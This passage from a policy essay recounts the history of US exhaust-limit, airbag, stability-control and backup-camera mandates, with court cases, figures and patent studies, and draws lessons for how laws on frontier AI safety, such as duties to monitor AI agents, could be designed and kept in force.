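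The EPA therefore had to predict what a car would emit at 50,000 miles, which it did by multiplying the car's emissions at 4,000 miles by a deterioration factor. It also corrected for the lead it expected in 1975 petrol, allowed for production cars being dirtier than prototypes, and assumed that owners would replace the converter once. The result depended heavily on such choices. In an invented example, a car that emits 0.25 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles would pass with a deterioration factor of 1.6, which gives 0.40 grams at 50,000 miles, but fail with a factor of 1.7, which gives 0.425.

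The EPA extrapolated further for General Motors, which had concentrated on a different type of catalyst. It started with emissions from the company's cars without a converter and calculated what they would have been with one of Engelhard's.

The EPA also heard from converter suppliers. Engelhard testified that one of its converters had stayed within the 1975 limits for 25,000 miles, and later in 1972 it announced that it had reached 50,000. Ford objected that Engelhard had used lead-free petrol and a special oil that drivers would not be able to buy, and had not followed the official driving cycle. The objections were reasonable, but by then Ford had contracted to buy up to 60 per cent of its converters from Engelhard. Chrysler dropped Engelhard as a supplier. Engelhard's officials told the EPA that this was punishment for contradicting Chrysler in public, while Chrysler said it had switched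 for economic reasons.

EPA engineers in Ann Arbor, Michigan, worked out why each company's test cars had failed and told the other companies about fixes that worked. The consent decree stopped the carmakers from sharing this information with each other, but the agency could pass it on. In several of Ford's tests, for example, the ceramic block had slipped out of its metal can, and the engineers recommended the clamshell mounting that Chrysler used.

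In May 1972 William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, refused to suspend the limits. Both sides could cite the National Academy of Sciences, which had reported in January that the necessary technology "is not available at this time" but that the larger manufacturers might succeed if they could replace catalysts, average the emissions of their production cars and rely on low-lead fuel.

### The court's worry about the leader

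The carmakers sued. In February 1973, Judge Leventhal, writing for the court, rejected their argument that technology was "available" only if it already existed when they applied. The EPA could count on improvements during the two years before production, but it had to give reasons for expecting them rather than speculate.

He then compared the two mistakes the EPA could make. Granting a delay that proved unnecessary would do little harm. The Academy expected one year's delay to add little pollution, because the rules for 1974 models already required large cuts. Refusing a delay when the technology wasn't ready could do grave economic damage. It could even increase pollution, because drivers who disliked the new cars would keep their old ones longer.

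George Allen, an EPA official, had argued the opposite at the hearings. He said the EPA could correct a mistaken refusal by relaxing the limits later, but could probably never undo a mistaken delay. Leventhal replied that relaxing the limits late would punish the company that had taken the law seriously. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors on converters. If the EPA held firm until 1974 and then relaxed the limits because one of the big three could not meet them, Ford would already have tooled up for cars that were cleaner but drove worse, while General Motors would get to sell cars that drove better.

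A regulator that changes its mind about a deadline could leave a firm with the problem of having adopted a safety measure alone. A company that expects the deadline to be postponed therefore has a good reason not to go first.

Leventhal also wrote that the EPA's power to shut down the car industry by refusing certificates, which it had in theory, would "undoubtedly never be exercised". About one in seven American jobs depended on car production.

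The judges declined to order a suspension themselves, according to Environmental Law Reporter's case summary, *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). They sent the matter back to the EPA, which had to support its prediction with better evidence. On 11 April, Ruckelshaus signed the Environmental Protection Agency's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973), which granted the one-year delay for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. The EPA suspended the nitrogen oxide limit in July. Hardly anyone disputed the July suspension, since the carmakers, the Academy and the EPA all agreed there had been little progress.

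The interim limits mattered more than the delay. The EPA made them strict enough that most cars would need an oxidation converter, and even stricter in California, the only state allowed to set its own limits for new cars. No large carmaker wanted to give up the California market. The table shows how the limits changed, in grams per mile.

| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
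| **Original limits for 1975 and 1976** | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| **1975, most of the country** | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| **1975, California** | 0.9 | 9 | 2.0 |
| **1977, most of the country** | 1.5 | 15 | 2.0 |
| **1977, California** | 0.41 | 9 | 1.5 |
| **1982, most of the country** | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

### Honda, General Motors and Volvo

In December 1972, the EPA had already certified that a Honda engine met the original 1975 limits without a converter, which weakened the claim that nobody could meet them. The engine ignited a small pocket of rich mixture, which then ignited a much leaner one, so the fuel burned more completely. Ford and Chrysler bought licences to make it, which was awkward when they asked Congress in 1973 to freeze the 1974 limits for several years. However, Honda's engine was small, and it could not meet the strictest nitrogen oxide limit without extra equipment that might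 have severely impaired it.

General Motors then broke with the other automakers. Its officials told Congress that converters were ready for 1975 models and would save enough fuel to pay for themselves. Because a converter cleans the exhaust after it leaves the engine, engineers could again tune the engine for efficiency. General Motors' 1974 cars had the worst fuel economy of any American maker's. The company had also invested about $215 million in converters, by one observer's estimate, and a freeze would have wasted much of that money.

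Congress kept the interim limits. In the 1975 model year, General Motors put converters on all its cars, even small ones that could have passed without them. Chrysler put them on 75 per cent, Ford on 70 per cent and American Motors on about a third. According to the National Research Council, 81 per cent of all new cars had an oxidation catalyst, up from zero a year earlier.

Nitrogen oxides took longer to control. In early 1975 a General Motors vice president called the three-way converter "a theoretical possibility". In June 1976 California's air regulator published tests of a Volvo that had one. Adjusted for 50,000 miles of wear, emissions from four cars averaged 0.20 grams of hydrocarbons, 2.8 of carbon monoxide and 0.17 of nitrogen oxides per mile. The car met every limit Congress had set in 1970, and it used less fuel than the dirtier Volvos on sale in other states.

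Volvo went first partly because better technology could justify the high price of its cars in America, which rising Swedish wages and a rising krona had made expensive. Dexter thinks that without foreign makers like Volvo and Saab, perhaps no one would have shown that the system was practical for mass production, and the limits might have ended up much weaker.

American carmakers objected that the Volvo had a four-cylinder engine and expensive fuel injection, that its oxygen sensor needed replacing every 15,000 miles, and that the world might not have enough rhodium. Ford's chief of car engineering called the regulator's statement "half a press release". The objections had some force, because the Volvo proved only that the limits were possible, not that every American car could meet them by 1978. The regulator itself recommended phasing the limits in by 1981.

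By then the EPA and Congress had extended the original deadlines three times, by the count of the Environmental Law Reporter (1977). The last extension, in 1975, came after some EPA scientists had said that converters might emit harmful amounts of sulphuric acid, a danger that never materialised. In the *Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977*, Congress delayed the hydrocarbon limit until 1980 and replaced the nitrogen oxide limit of 0.4 grams with one of 1.0 gram from 1981. Even the relaxed limit was enough to spread the Volvo's technology. In the 1981 model year, 69 per cent of new cars had three-way catalysts, fuel injection or both.

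### What the law forced and what it hastened

It seems likely that some Californian cars would have had converters by the end of the 1970s even without the new law. Federal officials had announced in February 1970 that they would tighten the limits for 1973 and 1975 models (Greco, 1971, *The Clean Air Amendments of 1970*), and California was free to set stricter ones. Suppliers had working converters, and General Motors had tested one by 1962.

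The regulation contributed even less to the electronics. Nobody in 1970 was trying to put a computer in every car. Bosch was already selling electronically controlled fuel injection, and microprocessors were getting cheaper for reasons unrelated to smog. Ann Johnson, in her history for Equitable Growth, argues that regulation got carmakers started on emissions, and that engineers then kept improving combustion with computers because the problem had become interesting in its own right.

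The law's contribution was to put converters on millions of cars at once and to make the unleaded petrol they needed available. In Europe, Ford and General Motors knew how to make converters, but through most of the 1980s they mostly left them off where no law required them. Converters became standard there only around 1993, when European limits effectively required them. This is a rough comparison because unleaded petrol was also scarce in Europe, though partly because no European law had yet created demand for it.

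### The features that mattered, and their AI equivalents

Several features of the law and the market around it seem to explain why the law worked. Some would be easier to copy for frontier AI than others.

- Congress wrote the percentage cuts into the statute, and a laboratory could measure them. The EPA could delay them but not bargain them away. For AI, a legislature could so far do this only for something narrow, such as a monitor's catch rate.
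- A company needed its certificate before it sold a car. A car does little harm before then, but an AI developer may use a new model internally for months before releasing it, so a certificate at release could come too late.
- The suspension clause was short, and a delay came with interim limits that still required new equipment. This gave the EPA something to do other than surrender or close down the car industry. An AI regulator would face the same choice if its only sanction was to ban the country's leading models. It would also need to announce any delay early, or it would punish the developer that had prepared.
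- The EPA could compel companies to hand over test data, and it employed engineers who understood them. AI developers may also hesitate to compare safety methods with competitors, for fear of competition law or of losing an advantage. A regulator with the same powers could pass on what worked without revealing trade secrets.
- Engelhard had no other product for carmakers to boycott, so it could afford to contradict them. A company that sells AI monitoring tools may depend on developers for access to their models, which makes it easier to silence. A right to have its tool officially tested would help.
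- California gave the three-way converter its first market. An American state could do the same for an AI safety method, provided that federal law left it the power.

The short deadline also influenced what companies built. Leventhal observed that Congress had hoped to push carmakers towards new kinds of engine, but that most of their work went into devices to clean the exhaust from the existing kind. Carmakers had four or five years to comply and billions of dollars invested in existing engines, so this was the sensible choice. Honda's engine and a lean-burning one from Chrysler were only ever used in their makers' own cars.

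An AI law with a similar deadline would probably produce monitors and filters that developers could attach to their existing models. If the safer way to build AI turns out to be a different training method, legislators would have to allow more time, perhaps by setting an interim standard that add-ons could meet, followed by one too strict for add-ons to meet.

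## Keeping a mandate in force against lawsuits and changes of government: the airbag

Congress set the exhaust limits behind the catalytic converter by statute. The airbag requirement dates from the same years but began as an agency rule, which NHTSA issued under a 1966 law and could therefore change without Congress. Regulators first proposed the rule in 1969, but airbags did not become compulsory in new cars until 1997. By 1983, the rule had already gone through about 60 official notices, according to Justice White (1983) in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.*, the Supreme Court ruling that preserved it.

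For most of its history the rule required "passive restraints", which protect people in a crash without them having to do anything. It did not mention airbags, but an airbag qualified, and so did an automatic seat belt, which is attached to the door and closes around the occupant. The table shows how often the deadline moved.

| Decision | Deadline for passive restraints |
|---|---|
| **July 1969 (proposal)** | January 1972 |
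| **November 1970** | July 1973 for front seats, July 1974 for all seats |
| **February 1972** | August 1975 |
| **1975** | August 1976 |
| **December 1976** | None |
| **1977** | 1982 models for large cars, 1984 models for all cars |
| **April 1981** | September 1982 for large cars |
| **October 1981** | None |
| **1984** | 10 per cent of 1987 models, rising to all 1990 models |
| **1991 (statute)** | Airbags in all cars from September 1997 and light trucks from September 1998 |

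### The first deadlines and the test dummy

NHTSA turned to passive restraints because few people wore seat belts. Only 1 to 5 per cent used a lap and shoulder belt together, Judge Peck (1972) wrote in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation*, the first big court case over the passive restraint rule.

The carmakers also went to the White House. In April 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of Ford complained about safety rules to President Nixon, whose taping system recorded the conversation. That October, NHTSA proposed letting carmakers put off passive restraints until 1975 if they fitted a device that made people buckle up.

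The carmakers argued in court that NHTSA could require only devices that were already developed. Judge Peck rejected this in December 1972, reasoning that the 1966 law would have changed nothing if NHTSA had to wait for carmakers to improve safety voluntarily. Two months later, Judge Leventhal rejected a similar argument about exhaust limits.

But the law also said that standards had to be "stated in objective terms". Peck took this to mean that a test must give identical results when repeated under identical conditions, and that the outcome must depend on instrument readings. The specifications for NHTSA's crash-test dummy were too loose to meet this requirement. They allowed the neck to be stiff or floppy, which changed the forces on the head, and they allowed similar variation in the chest and head. A car could therefore pass with its manufacturer's dummy and fail with NHTSA's. NHTSA promised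 to disregard such a failure if a difference between the dummies had caused it, but Peck replied that this left the decision to NHTSA's opinion.

He concluded that a regulator can make an industry develop a new safety device, but can't make it develop the instrument for testing it at the same time. NHTSA had to specify a better dummy and then give carmakers a reasonable time to comply. Judge Miller dissented, warning that this would indefinitely postpone a device expected to save lives. He thought the law required a measurable standard, but didn't require the test to be finished when NHTSA issued the standard.

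The carmakers had also argued that the dummy was a poor predictor of what would happen to real people. Peck did not rule on that. The decision therefore required NHTSA to make its dummies consistent with one another, but not to check whether they represented everyone who rides in a car.

### The interlock and General Motors' airbag cars

For cars built between August 1973 and August 1975, carmakers could choose between passive restraints and seat belts with an ignition interlock, which prevented the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Most chose the interlock. Drivers hated it, partly because a bag of shopping on the passenger seat could keep the car from starting.

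In 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks or accepting them as a way to comply. It also gave itself the power to veto any future passive-restraint standard. The interlock had been the carmakers' alternative to the airbag, but NHTSA got much of the blame. In *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation* (1979), an appeals court wrote that the 1972 rule "foundered both in the courts and in Congress".

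General Motors had meanwhile tried selling airbags. Lee and colleagues recount that the company put them in 1,000 Chevrolets for a field test, ordered 100,000 sensor systems from the supplier Eaton, and offered airbags as an option on some Cadillacs, Buicks and Oldsmobiles. From 1974 to 1976 it sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags, even though buyers who chose them avoided the interlock. General Motors then gave up and joined the opponents of the rule.

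These sales are weak evidence of what buyers wanted, because the option came only on larger cars and few people had seen an airbag work. But they show what can happen to a company that prepares for a mandate whose deadline keeps moving. General Motors' investment in catalytic converters gave it a reason to defend the exhaust limits in Congress because the deadline was close, whereas its investment in airbags had failed before any mandate took effect.

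### The 1977 rule and its withdrawal

In June 1976 the Department of Transportation (1976) announced a public hearing on the rule and proposed delaying it another year. That December, a month after President Gerald Ford lost the election, his transportation secretary, William Coleman, suspended the requirement. Coleman accepted that passive restraints were technically and economically feasible, but he expected the public to resist them, so he proposed a demonstration with up to 500,000 cars to win people over first.

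Brock Adams, his successor under President Carter, thought the demonstration unnecessary. In 1977 he issued a new mandate, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year. The appeals court upheld it in the *Pacific Legal Foundation* case, and Congress did not use its veto.

The weakness of Adams's rule was its first deadline, which fell after the next presidential election. In February 1981 President Reagan's transportation secretary, Andrew Lewis, reopened the question because of the car industry's economic difficulties. NHTSA withdrew the rule in October, ten months before it was to take effect, as Judge Mikva notes in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co*. Adams had given up the demonstration cars to get a mandate, so the withdrawal left the government with neither.

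NHTSA treated the carmakers' choice of device as a reason to drop the rule, and did not claim that airbags had turned out badly. In 1977 it had expected carmakers to put airbags in 60 per cent of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981 they planned automatic belts for about 99 per cent. Most of these were belts that an owner could easily detach for good, in effect the weakest device that the rule allowed. NHTSA said it could no longer count on belt use rising by even five percentage points, and that so small a gain would not justify a cost of about $1 billion.

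### What State Farm requires of an agency that withdraws a rule

State Farm, a car insurer with an interest in fewer injury claims, sued, and Mikva's court set the withdrawal aside, partly because it thought Congress had shown support for passive restraints, for example in votes on a 1980 bill that never became law. In June 1983 the Supreme Court also ruled against NHTSA, but it rejected this part of the reasoning because votes that do not produce a statute do not bind a regulator.

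The carmakers had argued that withdrawing a rule is like never making one, so courts should hardly review it at all. White disagreed. Once a regulator has decided that a rule serves the purposes of the law, it has to explain why it no longer thinks so. Under his opinion, an agency that withdraws a rule must:

- examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made";
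- consider obvious alternatives that already fall within the rule;
- explain the evidence instead of merely declaring "substantial uncertainty", and normally say why it isn't looking for more evidence first;
- defend its decision with the reasons it gave at the time, because courts will not accept reasons that its lawyers think of later.

NHTSA failed the second requirement. If detachable belts were useless, it could have stopped accepting them and required airbags, but its 1981 statement never discussed that option. All nine justices agreed on this point.

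The justices split five to four over the belts. White noted that, in surveys, drivers of cars with automatic belts had worn them more than twice as often as drivers with ordinary belts. NHTSA had some reason to discount these surveys, since the cars had interlocks and their buyers were not typical. But White thought it had overlooked inertia, because an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it, while an ordinary belt must be fastened on every trip. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four, found NHTSA's explanation of the belts adequate. He added that a new administration may reasonably reassess a rule's costs and benefits, as long as it stays within the law.

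*State Farm* sent the matter back to NHTSA without reinstating the 1977 deadline, and the agency could have withdrawn the rule again with better reasons. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Supreme Court said that an agency need not prove its new policy better than the old one, but must explain itself more fully when it contradicts its earlier findings of fact. *State Farm* therefore slows a government that wants to repeal a rule and gives opponents a way to expose weak reasons, but it can't stop a government that justifies the repeal adequately.

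It also protects less well against delay. A one-year postponement may end before a court can rule on it, and NHTSA postponed the rule several times before withdrawing it.

### From Dole's compromise to a statute

In July 1984 Elizabeth Dole, Reagan's second transportation secretary, restored the requirement in stages. Carmakers had to put passive restraints in 10 per cent of 1987 models, 25 per cent of 1988 models, 40 per cent of 1989 models and all 1990 models. A car with a driver's airbag counted as one and a half cars during the phase-in, which encouraged carmakers to choose airbags over belts.

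Dole also included an escape clause. The requirement would lapse if, by April 1989, states with two-thirds of the population had passed laws that made people wear seat belts and met certain conditions. Carmakers funded a campaign for such laws. Many states passed them, but too few of the laws met the conditions, so the requirement stayed. Observed belt use rose from about 14 per cent in 1984 to nearly half in 1990. According to a Department of Justice brief, another lawsuit reached the Supreme Court in December 1986, after the phase-in had begun.

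Chrysler made airbags standard in all its American-built cars in 1988, and Ford began fitting them more widely in 1989. In 1991 Congress required airbags by name, for both the driver and the front passenger. This requirement was a design standard, although it followed two decades of argument over a performance standard. It was also close to a codifying mandate, since carmakers were already moving to airbags.

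Customers' preference for airbags is weak evidence that the mandate was unnecessary, because Dole's rule had already required every carmaker to install either airbags or automatic belts. Buyers in 1990 were choosing between an airbag and an awkward automatic belt, while General Motors' customers in 1974 could easily choose a car with neither. The Mercatus Center's *Advanced Air Bags*, a free-market research centre's critique of NHTSA's later airbag rules, nevertheless argues that regulators followed the market. Albaum (2005), in *Safety Sells*, a history supported by an insurers' institute on whose board he had served, agrees that airbags beat automatic belts because customers thought them safer.

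### The people whom early airbags killed

By June 1998 NHTSA had confirmed that inflating airbags had killed 105 people, according to the Mercatus Center. Sixty-one were children, 40 were drivers and four were adult passengers. Thirteen of the children were infants in rear-facing seats, which put their heads close to the bag. Most of the older children had not been properly strapped in, and braking before the crash had thrown them forward. Only 11 of the 40 drivers were known to have been wearing their belts properly, but small drivers sitting within ten inches of the bag were at risk even when belted.

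NHTSA's crash test had contributed to these deaths. It simulated a crash into a solid barrier at 30 miles per hour, using an unbelted dummy the size of an average man. The bag had to fill quickly enough to stop the dummy, so engineers gave it a powerful inflator. A child or a small driver could be so close that the bag struck them while it was still expanding. The test used no dummies of their size, so it did not reward carmakers for a gentler bag that would have spared them, and such a bag might have failed the test.

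The danger was known by 1972, when Peck's opinion mentioned the risk to a child standing near the dashboard and reported that Eaton expected to solve it "in the near future".

In March 1997 NHTSA let carmakers use a different test, in which the vehicle stops suddenly without hitting a barrier, so that they could install less powerful airbags. It later allowed people at special risk to have an on-off switch fitted. In 1998 Congress ordered a further redesign, and NHTSA proposed tests with dummies representing a small woman, an infant, a three-year-old and a six-year-old. Carmakers could pass the child tests by making the bag inflate gently or by keeping it from inflating when a child was in the seat.

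The weaker airbags seem to have helped quickly. Early data from only 115 crashes suggested that they had almost eliminated deaths of short women in minor collisions. NHTSA attributed more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to airbags inflating in low-speed crashes, and nearly nine in ten of those deaths happened in vehicles built before 1998.

The Mercatus Center concludes that even a performance standard can lock in a bad design, and that buyers should be free to switch their airbags off. It is right about the standard, since carmakers had designed airbags to pass the test. A switch would help child passengers less, because they don't choose the car or the setting. The remedy that worked was changing the test, which NHTSA could do without waiting for Congress to repeal anything.

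### Lives saved, and lives lost to delay

Researchers have to estimate how many deaths airbags prevent, because nobody can observe a prevented death. They compare deaths in cars with and without airbags, often using side and rear crashes, where a front airbag does little, to adjust for other differences between the cars. NHTSA estimated that airbags reduced deaths in frontal crashes by about 30 per cent. At that rate, 70 deaths in frontal crashes of cars with airbags imply that 100 people would have died without them, so the airbags saved 30 lives.

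By about 1998, NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 3,148 lives, or roughly 30 for each confirmed death caused by an airbag. About 72 per cent of the people saved had not been wearing a seat belt. NHTSA expected airbags to save 3,200 lives a year once every car had them, close to its later estimate of 2,790 lives saved in 2017.

Its earlier forecasts for passive restraints were much higher. In 1977 it predicted they would save about 12,000 lives a year, and in 1980 about 9,000. Part of the gap comes from the rise in belt use, which left fewer people for airbags to save.

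Mashaw and Harfst write in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* that deferring to the industry's timetable "may well have cost lives". The number is uncertain. The 1981 withdrawal and the 1984 compromise delayed the date for passive restraints in all new cars by six years, from the 1984 to the 1990 model year. If the restraints eventually save a steady number of lives each year, the delay eventually results in the loss of six years' worth of those lives. That is roughly 19,200 lives if the restraints save 3,200 a year, or 54,000 if they save the 9,000 a year that NHTSA forecast in 1980.

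But the true figure could be near zero if NHTSA was right in 1981 that people would have detached their automatic belts. Airbags from the early 1980s might also have killed more children. And without the delay, there would have been no escape clause to give carmakers a reason to campaign for seat belt laws, and those laws probably saved many lives.

### Why converters reached cars first

Gerard and Lave compared the airbag mandate with the exhaust limits and attributed the different results to politics and regulation, not to the complexity or cost of the technology. NHTSA could postpone its own rule whenever it chose, while the EPA could grant only one short suspension before carmakers had to ask Congress for any further delay. Carmakers therefore had more reason to bet that the airbag rule would be dropped.

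Because both devices had appeared on cars by 1975, Gerard and Lave infer that carmakers had suitable devices in time. Lee and colleagues object that this treats the technology as a "black box". They think a first appearance is weak evidence that a complicated system, which carmakers must develop with their suppliers, is ready for every car.

To look inside the box, they counted patents. They searched American patent records by keyword and by category, removed irrelevant results, and found 2,108 patents on emission control and 6,357 on car safety, mostly from the late 1960s to the late 1990s. They then tested whether inventors applied for more patents after regulation became more demanding. As a measure of how demanding it was, they used the estimated cost of the equipment in the previous year. In simplified form, their model is:

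expected patents = exp(a + b × log(last year's cost) + c × all car patents + an effect for each year)

Including the number of all car patents controls for general growth in invention. The coefficient b measures how strongly patents in the field rise with cost.

| Patents on | b (standard error) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| **All safety devices** | 0.356 (0.123) | Yes |
| **Airbags** | 0.907 (0.227) | Yes |
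| **Seat belts** | 0.386 (0.281) | No |
| **All emission controls** | −0.085 (0.088) | No |
| **Catalysts** | 0.004 (0.109) | No |

For safety devices as a whole, a 10 per cent rise in cost was associated with about 3.4 per cent more patents. For emission control, the famous success, cost had no detectable effect. Lee and colleagues think this is because the average includes the 1980s, when emission rules did not change. They point instead to the year effects, which were high in most of the 1970s and again in the 1990s, when new limits were coming.

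The year effects for airbags also follow the rule's history. They were positive from 1971 to 1973, turned negative in 1974, and reached their lowest point in 1983, two years after the withdrawal. This fits the idea that inventors lose interest in a technology when they no longer expect it to be mandated.

The study has serious limits. Many inventions are never patented, and a trivial patent counts as much as an important one. A year effect also includes everything else that happened that year, such as changes in fuel prices or cheaper electronics. Lee and colleagues acknowledge using industry-wide totals. With one total per year and a separate effect for nearly every year, the model has little information left to estimate the effect of cost.

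Even a perfect patent count would not settle the dispute, because it measures how much people invented, not whether a device was ready. If anything, the results suggest that both mandates stimulated invention, but they don't explain why only the catalytic converter was in most new cars by 1975. The technology probably explains part of the early delay, since an airbag, unlike a converter, can kill the person it is supposed to protect. It explains much less of the delay after 1976, when Coleman suspended the rule despite finding passive restraints feasible.

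### Postponed AI duties and the choice of legal form

Governments have already postponed or withdrawn duties on AI developers. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did not have to justify the change as NHTSA had to in *State Farm*, because that duty applies to agencies and not to a president's own orders.

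The European Union postponed deadlines in its AI Act too, even though the Act is a statute. The Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, were to apply from August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. An amending law moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline and about eight months after the European Commission proposed it.

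One of the Commission's main reasons was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late. The crash-test dummy raised much the same problem. A legislature that sets a duty before anyone has written the test gives companies a fair argument for delay. AI tests are also hard to make repeatable, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If an American AI law copied the word "objective" from the 1966 act, a court that followed Peck could strike down a test for giving varying results. The law could avoid this by defining a pass as a success rate over many trials, with a stated margin of error.

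A determined majority can undo any legal mandate, but some forms are much harder to undo than others. A president can cancel an executive order with a signature. An agency that wants to withdraw a rule must build a case that will survive in court, which can take years. A duty in an American statute lasts until both houses of Congress and usually the president agree to change it. The exhaust limits were better protected than the airbag requirement because they were written into a statute, while the airbag requirement was an NHTSA rule.

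A statute also makes mistakes harder to correct. The 1991 airbag law did relatively little harm in this way because it required airbags but left the crash test to NHTSA, which could correct it. An AI statute could similarly set the duty, the deadline and the longest permissible delay, and leave a regulator to write and revise the tests. If the tests were late, a simpler interim duty could take effect, such as monitoring AI agents and publishing how often the monitor fails.

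The timing of the first deadline also matters. Adams set his first deadline more than four years ahead, and a new government withdrew the rule before any carmaker had to comply. Dole's first stage covered only a tenth of cars, but it began within about two years and under the same president. An AI law could start with a modest requirement soon after enactment, so that by the next election some developers have already paid to comply and have a reason to oppose repeal. The law should also give outsiders a clear right to sue, since the airbag rule would probably have ended in 1981 if an insurer had not been able to challenge its withdrawal.

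## Requiring what some companies already do: from stability control to AI safety frameworks

By the time Congress required airbags in 1991, carmakers were already adopting them. The legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst argue that most of NHTSA's later rules followed the same pattern. In its early years the agency tried to force carmakers to develop new technology. From the mid-1980s it issued few important rules and relied mainly on recalling defective cars. When it went back to writing rules around 2000, it mostly required equipment that many cars already had.

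Mashaw and Harfst found that all eight major rules NHTSA issued between 2003 and 2013 covered equipment that carmakers had already installed, had promised to install, or could easily install with existing technology. In 2009, for example, NHTSA required most heavy tractors to stop from 60 miles per hour within 250 feet, and assured manufacturers that existing brakes could do it. It had first proposed a limit of 217 feet in 1970.

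Their explanation is that NHTSA learned which rules it could get past the courts, Congress and the White House. In the agency's first twenty years, companies, trade associations and a conservative foundation sued 13 times to have its rules struck down, and it lost six of those cases. Congress had turned against it over the ignition interlock. Later, White House budget officials wanted proof that each rule's benefits exceeded its costs. A codifying mandate avoids most of this trouble. A carmaker can hardly argue in court that a device is impracticable when its own dealers are selling it, and the added cost is low because most cars already have the device. In the next thirty years, only seven lawsuits of any kind challenged NHTSA's rulemaking. None came from a major carmaker or its trade association, and four came from public interest groups or individuals who wanted the agency to do more.

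Mashaw and Harfst call these rules largely "illusory". They think most of the equipment would have spread anyway, because buyers come to expect it and because leaving it out is legally risky. In a product liability case, a court compares a car's design with what the rest of the industry does.

### Crediting a mandate with the difference it makes

If 70 per cent of new cars would have had a device without a rule, the rule deserves credit only for the remaining 30 per cent:

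lives credited = (share with the rule − share without it) × lives saved if every car has the device

If carmakers would have fitted a device to 70 per cent of cars anyway, and the device would save 1,000 lives a year if every car had it, then a rule requiring it accounts for 300 of those lives. Likewise, the rule accounts only for the cost of fitting the device to the remaining 30 per cent of cars.

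Congress told NHTSA to consider requiring power windows to reverse when something blocks them. In 2009 the agency proposed requiring this only for one-touch windows, virtually all of which already reversed, and estimated that the rule would have no costs or benefits. A congresswoman called the choice embarrassing, and NHTSA dropped the proposal in 2011.

### Stability control

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid, which helps the driver keep it on course. In crash data that NHTSA studied, the system cut fatal single-vehicle crashes by 55 per cent for cars and 50 per cent for light trucks. It first appeared on American cars in 1998. According to NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis FMVSS No. 126 Electronic Stability Control Systems* (2007), 29 per cent of 2006 models had it, and carmakers' own plans would have brought it to 71 per cent of 2011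 models. NHTSA's rule required it on all light vehicles from September 2011, with exceptions for some small manufacturers.

NHTSA estimated that stability control would save 5,319 to 9,611 lives a year once every vehicle had it. It attributed 1,547 to 2,534 of those to the rule, which would raise the share of new vehicles with stability control from 71 to 100 per cent. A complete system cost $479, including the antilock brakes it depends on, but the added cost averaged $58 across all new vehicles, or $985 million a year in total.

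Mashaw and Harfst object that even this is too generous, because it assumes that carmakers would have stopped at 71 per cent. Ford had already announced that it would put stability control on all its vehicles. Mashaw and Harfst extend the industry's trend and estimate that every new vehicle would have had it between 2012 and 2015 without a rule.

Their objection changes the sum a great deal. Suppose the share without a rule had risen steadily from 71 per cent of 2011 models to all 2015 models:

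| Model year | With the rule | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2011** | 95% | 71% | 24 points |
| **2012** | 100% | 78.25% | 21.75 points |
| **2013** | 100% | 85.5% | 14.5 points |
| **2014** | 100% | 92.75% | 7.25 points |
| **2015** | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The differences add up to 67.5 percentage points, or about two-thirds of one year's new vehicles. Over its lifetime, one fully equipped model year saves about as many people as a fully equipped fleet saves in a single year. So from 2011 on, the rule would have saved roughly 3,600 to 6,500 people in total, instead of 1,547 to 2,534 every year indefinitely.

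That is still a lot of people, and the cost shrinks proportionally, so the rule remains good value. "Illusory" seems too strong a word for it. The rule also brought the device sooner to buyers of cheaper cars, since carmakers tend to put new safety equipment on luxury models first.

### Backup cameras

Infiniti offered a backup camera in the United States on its 2002 models. A 2008 law, named after a two-year-old boy whose father had backed over him, required NHTSA to improve drivers' rear view, but the agency repeatedly missed its deadline. It issued the rule in 2014, a day before a court was due to hear a lawsuit over the delay, and required full compliance by May 2018.

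By then cameras were already spreading. Automotive Fleet cites an estimate by an insurers' institute that 46 per cent of 2014 models sold had one as standard. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014) forecast 73 per cent by 2018 without the rule, and put the cost of equipping the rest at $546 million to $620 million a year. Associated Press' *US to require rearview cameras* (2014) gives the cost per vehicle as $132 to $142, or $43 to $45 if the car already had a screen.

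Light vehicles were backing over and killing about 210 people a year, nearly a third of them children under five. NHTSA expected cameras to prevent 28 to 33 per cent of these deaths, or 58 to 69 a year, once every vehicle had one, in about 2054. It credited the rule itself with preventing 13 to 15 of those deaths a year. The rule's costs exceeded its benefits in money terms, and Mashaw and Harfst doubt that White House reviewers would have accepted it if Congress had not ordered it.

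The cameras also show why it is hard to estimate what share of vehicles would have a device without a rule. Carmakers had known since 2008 that a requirement was coming, so the law may have caused some of the 73 per cent. NHTSA therefore made a second estimate that assumed only half of the latest increase came from the market. That lowered the share without a mandate to 59 per cent and raised both the costs and the benefits of the law and the rule by about half. NHTSA thought 73 per cent was more likely. A Chrysler engineer told Automotive Fleet that customers had been asking for cameras anyway, and the U.S. Department of Transportation also cited consumer demand when it announced the rule.

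### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses sensors such as cameras and radar to detect an imminent collision, and brakes if the driver doesn't. Honda's luxury brand, Acura, sold an early version in the United States on its 2006 models. In 2016 twenty carmakers promised to put it on nearly all their American vehicles by 2022. By the end of 2023 each had it on at least 95 per cent, according to *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report on Boursorama.

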